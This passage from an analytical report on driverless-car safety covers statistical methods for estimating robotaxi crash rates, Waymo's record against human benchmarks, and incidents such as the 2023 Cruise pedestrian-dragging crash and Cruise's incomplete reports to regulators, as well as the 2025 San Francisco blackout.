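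Jang tried sharing data between cities in this way, using 648 Waymo crashes in four cities over 116 million miles. Each city's own record got a weight between 0.12 and 0.46, so more than half of each estimate came from the other cities. This predicted crashes much better than treating each city alone. However, many of the crashes were minor, and borrowing from past releases works only to the extent that a new release differs from them about as much as they differed from each other. A new architecture may be a much bigger change.

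### Adding what engineers already know

The rule of three uses only driverless miles, so it gives the same result for an untested car as for one that has passed years of simulation and supervised testing. A Bayesian analysis can include that earlier evidence as well. The assessor starts with a prior, a description of how likely each possible crash rate seems before the driverless test, and updates it as driverless miles accumulate. But nobody can justify an exact prior for something as rare as a fatal crash, and an optimistic prior can produce an optimistic result by itself.

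Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao, Peter Bishop and colleagues, who study the reliability of safety-critical software, have developed a more cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a belief that the evidence supports, such as "we are 90% confident that this car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate". Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favorable conclusion.

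For a clean record, that worst case is simple. It puts the 90% on a car that only just meets the goal, and the other 10% on a car slightly worse than a human driver. A much worse car would probably have crashed already, so the one that is barely too dangerous is the hardest to rule out. If h is the human rate and g is the goal, then

odds that the car is good enough after n clean miles = odds before × e^((h − g)n).

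A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and 95% means 19 to 1, so raising confidence from 90% to 95% takes enough clean miles to multiply the odds by 2.1. If h is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and g is a hundredth of that, this takes about 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure.

| Confidence before the test that the car meets the goal | Death-free miles needed for 95% confidence that it is no worse than people |
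|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The last row shows the method's weakness. An assessor who starts with 95% confidence doesn't need the test. The worst-case calculation guards against a convenient choice of prior, but it can't show whether the engineers' 90% confidence was justified. A company may be just as confident when its cars have a fault it hasn't discovered.

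Completing the 50,000-mile stage without an injury crash adds only a little confidence. If the engineers start out 90% confident that their car has at most a tenth as many injury crashes as San Francisco's drivers, a clean record raises their confidence that it is no worse than those drivers to 92.4%. For deaths, the change is too small to notice.

The method is more helpful for deciding how far to drive next. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that the car has no fault capable of causing a serious crash, but have no idea how likely such a crash is if they are wrong. Before any driverless miles, the worst-case chance of a serious crash in the first 50,000 is 10%. After 50,000 clean miles, the worst-case chance for the next 50,000 falls to 2.6%, because a car likely to crash in the second stretch would often have crashed in the first. If the company drives 500,000 miles next instead, the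 worst-case chance is 7.3%. This kind of reasoning, which Strigini, Bishop and colleagues have used to support gradual expansion, applies even when no one can yet show that the car is as safe as a human driver.

Updates weaken this evidence too. If engineers are 95% confident in the old version and 90% confident that the new one is no worse, they can safely claim only 85% confidence in the new one, because in the worst case the 5% and 10% doubts add up to 15%.

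### Could supervised miles count?

When companies first remove the safety driver, they have far more supervised miles than driverless ones, so combining the two would help a great deal in estimating reliability. For the software, a supervised mile in which the safety driver never touches the controls is much like a driverless mile. But drivers take over just when a crash seems most likely, so leaving out those moments would make the software look safer than it is. A drug trial would have the same bias if patients dropped out shortly before they got worse and the results counted only those who stayed.

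The company would therefore have to use counterfactual simulation to find every takeover that prevented a crash, and count each one as a crash. Supervised miles could then go into the same formula as driverless ones if the simulations were always right and the software, the roads and other people's behavior were the same with and without a safety driver. The software would also have to work without relying on the driver, unlike Uber's, which waited a second before braking.

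The simulations would have to be extremely accurate. Waymo's safety drivers in Phoenix took over at least once every 210 miles in 2019, or about 4,800 times per million miles. Suppose a company has a million supervised miles with takeovers at that rate, and in simulation none of the takeovers turns out to have prevented an injury crash. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of three injury crashes per million miles, just below the Austin benchmark. But if the simulator missed an injury crash in one takeover out of 1,000, the true driverless rate is 4.8 per million, well above the benchmark. More supervised miles would not correct this, because the number of missed crashes would rise with the number of miles.

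A company could allow for the error by assuming that a certain share of the takeovers it judged unnecessary did prevent crashes, but it can't measure that share until it tests without a safety driver.

Supervised miles can also help justify the prior in a conservative Bayesian calculation. The assessor can take the simulator's weaknesses into account when deciding whether 90% confidence is reasonable. But an assessor who relies on a million supervised miles to reach 90% must leave them out of n, because the same miles can't be used twice.

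## Do driverless cars crash less than human drivers, and less than supervised ones?

Waymo's driverless cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas, and researchers outside the company have reached a similar result by other methods. Comparing driverless cars with supervised ones is much harder, because the two kinds of fleet differ in more than whether a safety driver is present. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Waymo, since few other companies publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

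### Waymo's 271.3 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The company compares the number of crashes its cars had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

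| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | Waymo's crashes | Expected with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 3 | 58 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 183 | 1,024 |
| Air bag going off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 80 | 437 |

The approximate crash counts are calculated from the rates and percentages Waymo publishes. Waymo's cars had three serious crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference, and the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. Results for some cities are less certain. In Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. Waymo gives no separate result for deaths because its cars have not yet driven far enough.

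Waymo's injury crash rate differs little between cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher quoted by Waymo (2026), considers this kind of consistency a strength of the results. The human benchmark varies much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles, but most of the difference between those two figures comes from the human benchmarks.

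The differences between types of crash are larger.

| Injury crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideswipes and similar | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary, after an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
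| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end crashes fall least, and they make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. The obvious explanation is that a car can avoid hitting the vehicle in front but can do little about the driver behind. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) separated the two cases in a smaller sample. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars only 40% less often, and that smaller drop could be due to chance.

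A robotaxi may also cause some of these crashes by braking when the driver behind doesn't expect it. But if that happened often enough to outweigh its other advantages, Waymo's cars would be rear-ended more often than human-driven cars, and the data show no sign of that.

### How the human benchmark is built

To estimate how often human drivers crash, Waymo starts with crashes recorded by police in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on surface streets and leaves out freeways, where it has driven few driverless miles. It then divides the number of vehicles that crashed by the miles people drove on those streets.

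The human crash rate has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a robotaxi company counts every crash that involves one of its cars. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so the fair comparison is with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make any fleet look 1.8 times worse than it is relative to human drivers.

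Waymo next corrects for crashes that never reach the police. The federal government estimates that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the human injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Finally, Waymo adjusts the benchmark for location. It divides the map into small cells and weights each cell's human crash rate by the share of Waymo's driving that takes place there.

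Waymo excludes crashes from its own count if nothing touched its car or if the car was legally parked, because the police data don't count such vehicles either.

Several of these choices change the result, and not all in the same direction.

| Choice | Effect on Waymo's apparent advantage |
|---|---|
| Adding unreported injury crashes to the human rate | Larger: 82% instead of 74% |
| Weighting by where Waymo drives | Larger where it drives mostly in dense districts |
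| Making no correction for unreported serious-injury and air-bag crashes | Smaller, if people leave some of these unreported too |
| Including drunk, tired and distracted drivers | Larger than in a comparison with sober, attentive drivers |
| Leaving serious crashes as "unknown" until the police report arrives | Larger, until it does |
| Ignoring the time of day | Unclear |

The correction for unreported crashes is reasonable because Waymo's sensors record even light contacts and federal rules require the company to report every alleged injury. But the 32% is a national estimate, and the true share may differ between cities.

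Time of day is hard to account for because Waymo's data on human mileage are annual averages. The company cites research showing that people crash more per mile late at night. If its cars drive more at night than people do, the human benchmark is too low and Waymo's real advantage is larger. Chen and Shladover argue instead that driving at night is easier for the car because it meets fewer other road users. Both could be right, since darkness and empty streets may be dangerous mainly for people who are drunk or falling asleep.

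A comparison with a study by Teoh and colleagues shows that location matters most in San Francisco. The researchers work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research organization that paid for the study. They also used police records and left out freeways, but they treated each urban area as a whole and did not correct for unreported crashes.

| Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's benchmark without the 47% | IIHS |
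|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

Without the correction, the two benchmarks are almost identical for Phoenix and Los Angeles, but for San Francisco Waymo's is still 3.6 times as high as the IIHS one. This is probably mainly because the IIHS area includes Oakland and the surrounding suburbs, while Waymo's cars drove mostly within the city during the years of the IIHS study. Waymo's figure is therefore the better match for the streets its cars used, and the company publishes the data for every cell so that others can check it.

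Waymo's cars would still have fewer injury crashes than human drivers if the lower benchmark were used. With the IIHS rate for San Francisco, raised by the same 47%, the reduction there would be 64% instead of 90%.

### Other ways to make the comparison

Teoh and colleagues accounted for unreported crashes by removing from Waymo's total the ones that most people would never have reported, rather than adding crashes to the human total. They read the narratives of 736 federal crash reports on Level 4 cars from July 2021 to December 2024, and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. They answered yes or maybe for 22%.

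In 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 crashes that researchers considered reportable, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a likely range of 60% to 75%. Deciding which crashes were reportable is subjective, but federal records provide a rough check. Police were involved in 68% of the crashes that the researchers considered reportable and 16% of the others.

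The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human one, based on two crashes. The San Francisco result is affected by the wide area already described. Police around San Francisco may also record fewer minor crashes, which would make human drivers look safer than they are. In their files, 53% of human drivers' crashes involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. The institute's president, David Harkey, concluded that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", as quoted in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

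Waymo's researchers have published two journal papers that use the company's method. In the first, Kusano and colleagues found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over 7.1 million miles, against a benchmark of 2.80. The second, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and split the crashes into eleven types. Crashes between vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction in that paper, but in the latest data the reduction in single-vehicle crashes is slightly larger.

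Between the first paper and June 2026, Waymo's injury rate rose from 0.41 to 0.67. Chance could easily explain the difference, because the first figure came from about three crashes. The human benchmark also rose, from 2.80 to 3.77, probably because Waymo had added cities and begun weighting by location, not because human drivers had become a third more dangerous. Because of these changes, Waymo's percentages from different years should not be compared too closely.

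The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared driverless cars with human drivers by counting liability claims, which people make when they hold the other party responsible for damage or injury. This method needs no police data. Over 25.3 million driverless miles in four cities, Waymo's cars drew nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, according to Jang. Those rates are 88% and 92% lower than the rates for human drivers in the same areas. Compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which tend to have better safety equipment, the rates were 86% and 90% lower.

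Insurance claims don't depend on what people report to the police, and they mostly leave out crashes in which somebody else ran into a Waymo, so they come closer to measuring the car's own mistakes. But Waymo had only two injury claims where human drivers would have had about 25, which is consistent with any reduction between roughly 71% and 99%. The human baseline also has a weakness. Chen and Shladover point out that an earlier version of the study, covering 3.8 million miles, relied on estimates of how far insured people drive in a year and combined San Francisco with Phoenix.

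All these methods need mileage data, but *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) does not, because it examines only what type a crash is likely to be once it has happened. It compares a national sample of police-reported human crashes with 828 federal reports on automated driving systems from 2021 to 2024, 576 of which involved vehicles with no driver on board. Jang used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to read each narrative and assign the crash to a federal category. Doyeon Jang is the sole author and names no employer or funder.

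Because companies report many crashes that police would never hear of, Jang repeated the analysis under several definitions of a reportable crash and kept only the two differences that held under all of them. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones (a quarter to a half as large), as did single-vehicle crashes (a fifth to a half as large). In rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit the driverless car about eight times as often as it hit the vehicle ahead.

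The AI model is the weak point. Its crash types matched the reports' coded fields only 74% of the time, and the reports have no field that Jang could use to check the turning crashes. The damage showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Companies write the narratives, and the model's classifications tended to follow their accounts of who hit whom. Jang therefore took the rear-end result from the coded fields.

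The mix of crash types also can't show whether a car is safe, because a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix. The study is useful here because it points in the same direction as Waymo's crash rates, which fell most for intersection and single-vehicle crashes, although it uses a different human comparison.

### When nobody is in the car

A driverless car often travels with no one aboard, between passengers or on the way to a charger. In the IIHS sample, 31 of Waymo's 64 reportable crashes involved an empty car. Of those 31, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with people in the Waymo. Some of the reduction in injuries therefore comes from having fewer people in the cars.

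Jang measured how much empty cars affect the comparison of crash severity. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human-driven cars. When Jang left out the empty cars, the driverless figure rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. As a rough calculation, if the same adjustment applied to Waymo's injury rate, its advantage would shrink from 82% to about 72%.

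The air-bag figures suggest the effect is no larger than that. A Waymo's air bags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and air-bag crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes. An empty car is a benefit on each trip, since nobody in it can get hurt, but if robotaxis add many empty miles to traffic, they also add chances to hit people outside the car.

Empty seats are a bigger problem for a comparison with supervised testing, because taking employees out of the cars can by itself lower the injury count. In Jang's data, 52% of the driverless cars had no passenger aboard, compared with 3% of the supervised ones.

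### Supervised and driverless cars in San Francisco

Chen and Shladover, at the University of California, Berkeley, made the comparison that comes closest to answering this question, and the California DMV funded their work. Their data include crash rates on San Francisco's streets, how far each fleet drove, and how often its crashes injured someone.

| Fleet | Period | Miles | Crashes | Per million miles | Share with a reported injury |
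|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's human drivers | 2020 | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 | 24% |
| Supervised cars of four companies | Dec. 2019 – Nov. 2022 | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 | 16% |
| Waymo, driverless | Sept. 2022 – Aug. 2023 | 995,000 | 14 | 14.1 | 0% |
| Cruise, driverless, unpaid trips | March 2022 – Aug. 2023 | 461,000 | 27 | 58.6 | 0% |
| Cruise, driverless, paid trips | June 2022 – Aug. 2023 | 266,000 | 17 | 63.9 | 12% |

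The human row is the least certain. Uber's drivers may not report every minor collision to the company, while the automated cars' operators had to report all of theirs, so the 15.5 figure is probably too low. The pandemic also made traffic unusual in 2020.

Cruise claimed 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers, relying on a University of Michigan study that put the human rate at one crash every 15,414 miles, or 65 per million miles. The Cruise rates in the table are slightly lower than that rate but about four times Uber's figure for human drivers. Chen and Shladover suspect that the Michigan study counted some crashes twice, because it combined two sets of data from overlapping fleets. Separately, those data sets gave 36 and 50 crashes per million miles.

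Cruise's rate may also be too high. The company had already published results for its first million miles, but the table includes only 727,000. Some of the missing miles may have been in other cities. If others were in San Francisco, the table could be counting crashes that happened during those miles but leaving out the miles themselves.

If we take the other rows at face value, Waymo's cars crashed about as often without safety drivers as the supervised fleets did with them. But 14 crashes are consistent with a rate of anywhere from 8 to 24 per million miles. The absence of injuries is also limited evidence, because at the supervised fleets' rate of 2.5 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo would still have had an 8% chance of having none.

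More miles would narrow those ranges but would not make the fleets comparable. The supervised miles are older, and Chen and Shladover think they came from a mix of mature and immature systems. A company removes the driver only when it considers the software ready, so the driverless fleet starts with an advantage that doesn't come from removing the driver. Companies can also send supervised cars to streets the cars can't yet handle alone. The driverless cars had a limited territory and did more of their driving at night.

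Driverless and supervised cars can also drive differently. When a supervised car hesitates, the person at the wheel may take over and drive on, but a driverless car keeps hesitating. Engineers may also have made the driverless car more cautious because nobody on board can correct its mistakes. That caution could lead to fewer crashes with pedestrians but more in which another vehicle hits the car from behind.

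Comparing cars from one company removes some of these differences, but not enough. Waymo's test cars had 63 crashes in 4.1 million miles in California between 2015 and 2019, or 15 per million, according to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021). Its driverless cars in San Francisco had almost the same rate, 14.1 per million. Yet the supervised cars that Schwall and colleagues studied in the Phoenix area in 2019 had only about three contacts per million miles. The roads and the software can therefore change the rate fivefold even among cars with a person at the wheel.

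The IIHS data offer weak evidence that safety drivers are good at stopping a car from running into things but can do little about being hit. The test car struck the other party in 1 of 41 reportable crashes with a safety driver on board, and in 17 of 105 with nobody on board to drive. However, the reports list another 12 crashes with both a driver on board and a remote operator, and the test car struck the other party in three of those. Including them brings the supervised figure to 4 of 53, and chance could then explain the difference.

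A proper test would run the same software on the same streets at the same hours, with safety drivers in a randomly chosen half of the cars. Short of that, companies could publish their supervised mileage for every place they test, not only California. Waymo's public total covers only driverless miles, so Teoh and colleagues could count its supervised crashes but not calculate a crash rate. They want the federal government to require companies to report mileage by month and place, with supervised and driverless miles listed separately.

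### How far Waymo's record reaches

Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars, with help from remote staff, had fewer injury crashes than human drivers on surface streets in the same five areas. It is poor evidence about driverless cars in general, because another company's cars can do much worse. In 2023, Waymo's record would not have predicted that of Cruise, whose cars had four times the crash rate in the same city over many of the same months.

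Studies that appear to cover the whole industry don't solve this, because most of their driverless data comes from Waymo too. Of the driverless crashes that Jang compared with human ones, 79% were Waymo's. Under a stricter definition of driverless, which counts only reports that list no operator, the share was 99.8%. That definition excluded all of Cruise's driverless cars, because Cruise had listed them as having a remote operator. Without Waymo, the rear-end result was in the same direction but had a much wider margin of error.

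The record also averages over years of changing software. In its first 71.1 million rider-only miles, Waymo had 34 crashes that set off an air bag, or 0.48 per million miles. In the next 200 million miles, it had about 46, or 0.23 per million. A change in the mix of cities probably doesn't explain the drop, because Waymo's air-bag crash rates vary little between cities. The cars have probably improved, in which case the overall average understates how well they drive now.

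Waymo's record also doesn't necessarily apply to its next city. Jang built a model to price insurance for new locations. Under a standard starting assumption about how much cities differ, its forecasts spanned several orders of magnitude, and Jang had to assume that cities are more alike to get usable predictions. That assumption may be sensible for a company with a long record in several cities, but a newcomer has no such record to support it.

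Waymo's driverless crash record from 2021 and 2022 was too small to show how safe its cars would turn out to be. According to the IIHS, the cars drove 852,000 driverless miles in those two years and had one crash that a person would have reported to the police. Human drivers would have averaged between three and four such crashes over the same distance, but about one time in eight they would have had one or none by chance.

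## What came to light only after the driver was removed?

Crash rates for driverless cars can take years to become informative, so a company that removes its safety drivers early needs some other benefit to justify the added risk. The obvious candidate is finding faults that supervised testing would miss.

One view is that removing the driver adds risk but no engineering knowledge, because engineers can learn as much from a well-analyzed takeover as from the crash it prevented. Philip Koopman made a similar argument in May 2022, after a driverless Cruise car held up a fire engine on its way to a fire. He wrote that keeping the safety drivers would not have slowed Cruise's development at all. If a driver never needs to act, the company has still completed its test and lost only the driver's wages.

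The opposite view is that some behavior appears only when nobody can take over, because a safety driver who brakes also prevents whatever the car would have done next. Companies usually describe the benefit in less specific terms. When Waymo first sent a car through San Francisco with nobody at the wheel, its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, credited "innumerable lessons from our riders" in the driverless Phoenix service, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Demonstrates Autonomous Driving Tech In San Francisco*. She also credited six months of passenger rides in San Francisco with safety drivers at the wheel, so companies can learn from passengers without removing the safety driver.

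To run trucks without drivers, the self-driving truck developer Waabi had to add backup hardware, software that continuously checks the truck's condition, and a way to manage trips remotely. A person at the wheel could do much of this work, so supervised driving would rarely test these parts fully. But Waabi tried them out on a closed course, which is an alternative to road testing with or without a safety driver.

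Five cases since 2023 show how far each view is right. The problems came variously from the absence of a safety driver, the number of miles driven or a new kind of road.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car in the next lane. The car ran over her, stopped, and then drove another 20 feet with her trapped underneath. Cruise (2024) published the two investigations it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. The timeline below follows *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), which combines their findings.

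| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman cross, but it does not consider that they might collide |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The system orders the car to brake and steer, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the system records a side impact |
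| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car, which is already moving |
| 5.8 | The system detects that a wheel is slipping and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

Cruise had programmed its cars to make an emergency stop and stay there after hitting a person head-on, but to clear the lane after a side impact. The woman was so close to the front of the car that its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, and the system wrongly placed her at the side. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stayed even after a side impact, but its map showed the edge of the lane in the wrong place.

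An attentive safety driver would very probably have prevented the dragging. The driver would have had 4.7 seconds to take over between the Nissan's impact and the moment the Cruise car set off again. Koopman thinks a person in the car might also have slowed it before it reached the woman.

But the driver would also have hidden the fault by taking over. The software that chose between staying and pulling over was used only after a crash, and only if nobody had taken control. Even replaying the takeover in simulation might not have exposed the fault, because the procedure Waymo published in 2020 ends when the car hits something. Engineers using it would have estimated how badly the first impact hurt the woman, but would not have simulated what the car did next.

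More driverless miles would not have reliably exposed the fault either. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise says it had driven just over five million miles before this first injury to a pedestrian. At the estimated rates, the chance of such a collision in five million miles was between 5% and 39%.

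Cruise took about three weeks to establish how the fault could recur, by searching its old driving data and running simulations. It could have done the same before the crash, or tested the car on a closed course with a dummy lying in front of it. But somebody would first have had to think of the situation, and Cruise got the idea from the crash. Some staff later called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a crash, and used the phrase "insane hypothetical".

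Other weaknesses could have come to light with a safety driver still in the car. While the woman was crossing the Cruise car's lane, before the Nissan hit her, the car sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Supervised cars could have shown the same behavior at ordinary crosswalks, without a takeover or a crash. Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. But Koopman points out that, by Exponent's own calculations, braking as soon as she entered the lane would have avoided contact.

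The crash also revealed problems in how the people supporting the car responded. A bystander called 911, and neither investigation contains any sign that Cruise or its contractors did. Remote staff in Arizona saw and heard the collision, but the company's incident team first classified it as minor and took two hours to raise it to the highest level. Most of the staff involved did not learn of the dragging until an engineer posted a message at 3:45 a.m. A safety driver would have known within seconds that someone was under the car and could have called for help. Cruise could have found this communication gap by running a drill with a parked car and a telephone.

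### What Cruise told regulators

Outsiders depend on the company's reports to learn what happened in a driverless crash. Cruise's federal report the next day was supposed to cover what happened before, during and after the crash, but it left out the dragging. A paralegal wrote it with little supervision from lawyers. In the follow-up report, due ten days after the crash, Cruise stated that there were no updates. It did not add that the car had moved again until its 30-day report in early November.

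More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on October 3. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". According to Cruise, a poor internet connection interrupted the video at the meetings with NHTSA and the California DMV, and nobody described the missing part aloud. NHTSA received the full video later that day. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24.

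Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede or influence its investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. NHTSA had already fined the company $1.5 million for incomplete reporting, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

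Cruise's first two federal reports described a crash that a human driver had set off, but omitted the software fault that made it worse. California's crash form for automated cars also asks for a narrative, but Cruise did not file the form because it understood it to apply only to cars with a testing permit. Its car was running under a deployment permit, so the move from testing to commercial service had removed one place where the dragging might have been recorded.

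### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. They had encountered broken lights in the city before, and Waymo (2023) reported having learned from them during the previous winter's storms. During the blackout, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

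In some cases, however, a car sent a remote agent a request to confirm that it could go, and waited for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. This time, the cars sent more requests than the agents could answer promptly.

Waymo (2026) gave the details to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some accounts mistakenly describe these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. The cars drove on by themselves after over 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve them after the rest. Some stops had other causes, such as congestion. The requests began to rise well above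 their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes later.

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency services. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency crews, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. If a test car is in the way, firefighters can ask its safety driver to move it. If the car is empty, they have to reach the company by phone, and the remote staff can't always move it.

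A rough calculation shows why smaller outages gave so little warning. Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty for all its cities. Suppose each request takes an agent 30 seconds, and each car in the affected area drives for four minutes between requests.

| | Small outage | Large outage |
|---|---|---|
| Cars in the affected area | 40 | 800 |
| Requests per minute if answers were immediate | 10 | 200 |
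| Requests the agents can answer per minute | 140 | 140 |
| Cars standing still at any moment | About 4 | About 240 |

These figures are invented, except for the number of agents. In the large outage, the agents can free 140 cars a minute, and each freed car then drives for four minutes, so at most 560 of the 800 cars can be moving at once. At least 240 are waiting, and some of them block the cars behind. Requests from other cities would make the delay worse.

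This failure required both a large fleet and cars without safety drivers. Safety drivers would have checked for traffic and driven on, and twenty supervised cars could not have overloaded the agents even if their drivers had waited for every answer. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the failure looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, which fits Waymo's account.

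In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that a car may be closer to Level 3 than Level 4 if it waits for advice by pausing in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. On this reading, Waymo's cars still relied on a human to rescue them, but that human was now in a remote center with many other cars waiting.

Even so, Waymo could have discovered the problem without a blackout. It could have used supervised cars to measure how often the system requests confirmation at a dark signal, then multiplied that rate by the number of dark signals its fleet would encounter in an outage. It could also have tested its remote centers by sending them thousands of artificial requests. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley had already called for emergency plans that covered overwhelmed remote assistants and robotaxis blocking the road.

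The company has since added an alert for sudden surges in such requests, and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power so that they ask less often. The second change reduces the load on the agents but removes some of the checks Waymo had introduced as a precaution. If the cars now cross more dark intersections without confirmation, a mistake is more likely to cause a collision instead of a traffic jam. Safety drivers can help test the crossings, and artificial requests can test the remote centers, but neither reproduces a city in which the phones, roads and emergency services are all overloaded at once. Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand some proof that the cars will cope with an earthquake.

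### School buses and flooded streets

In the same month as the blackout, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars after several had passed school buses with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. In May 2026, it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* mentions a recall of more than 3,000 cars over standing water.

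Either fault could also have occurred with a safety driver in the car. If a supervised car fails to stop for a school bus, its safety driver can take over and report it. Engineers can replay such a takeover with more confidence than most, because a stopped bus or a pool of water does not react to the car. The replay can show fairly reliably whether the car would have stopped on its own, but not whether a child would have stepped out in front of it.

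Such faults show up in a large fleet because it has so many chances to make them. Suppose a car wrongly passes one stopped school bus in 500. If 3,000 driverless cars each meet one stopped school bus per school day, the fleet will break the law about six times a day. Twenty supervised cars on ordinary routes would meet 20 such buses a day, and their drivers would see the error about once every 25 school days. If they followed school routes and each met ten buses a day, they would see it every two or three days.

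Supervised fleets can therefore make up for having fewer miles by seeking out hazards, if testers know what to look for. Waymo could also have parked a bus on a closed course and extended its stop arm. Floods are harder to test because heavy rain is rare in some test areas and a camera may not show how deep the water is, but a test driver can still approach a flooded road and stop at the edge. The flooding problem may have become more visible as Waymo expanded into wetter places than Phoenix, but without a breakdown by city and weather, nobody outside the company can separate the effect of new roads from that of more miles.

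The lack of a safety driver did matter in the school-bus incident that Senator Markey's office cited, in which a remote agent gave the car wrong information. A safety driver would have been looking at the bus directly. To find this kind of error, a company has to test the car and its remote agent together. It can do this with a safety driver on board, as long as the driver lets the agent answer first and takes over only if the car then starts to do something dangerous.

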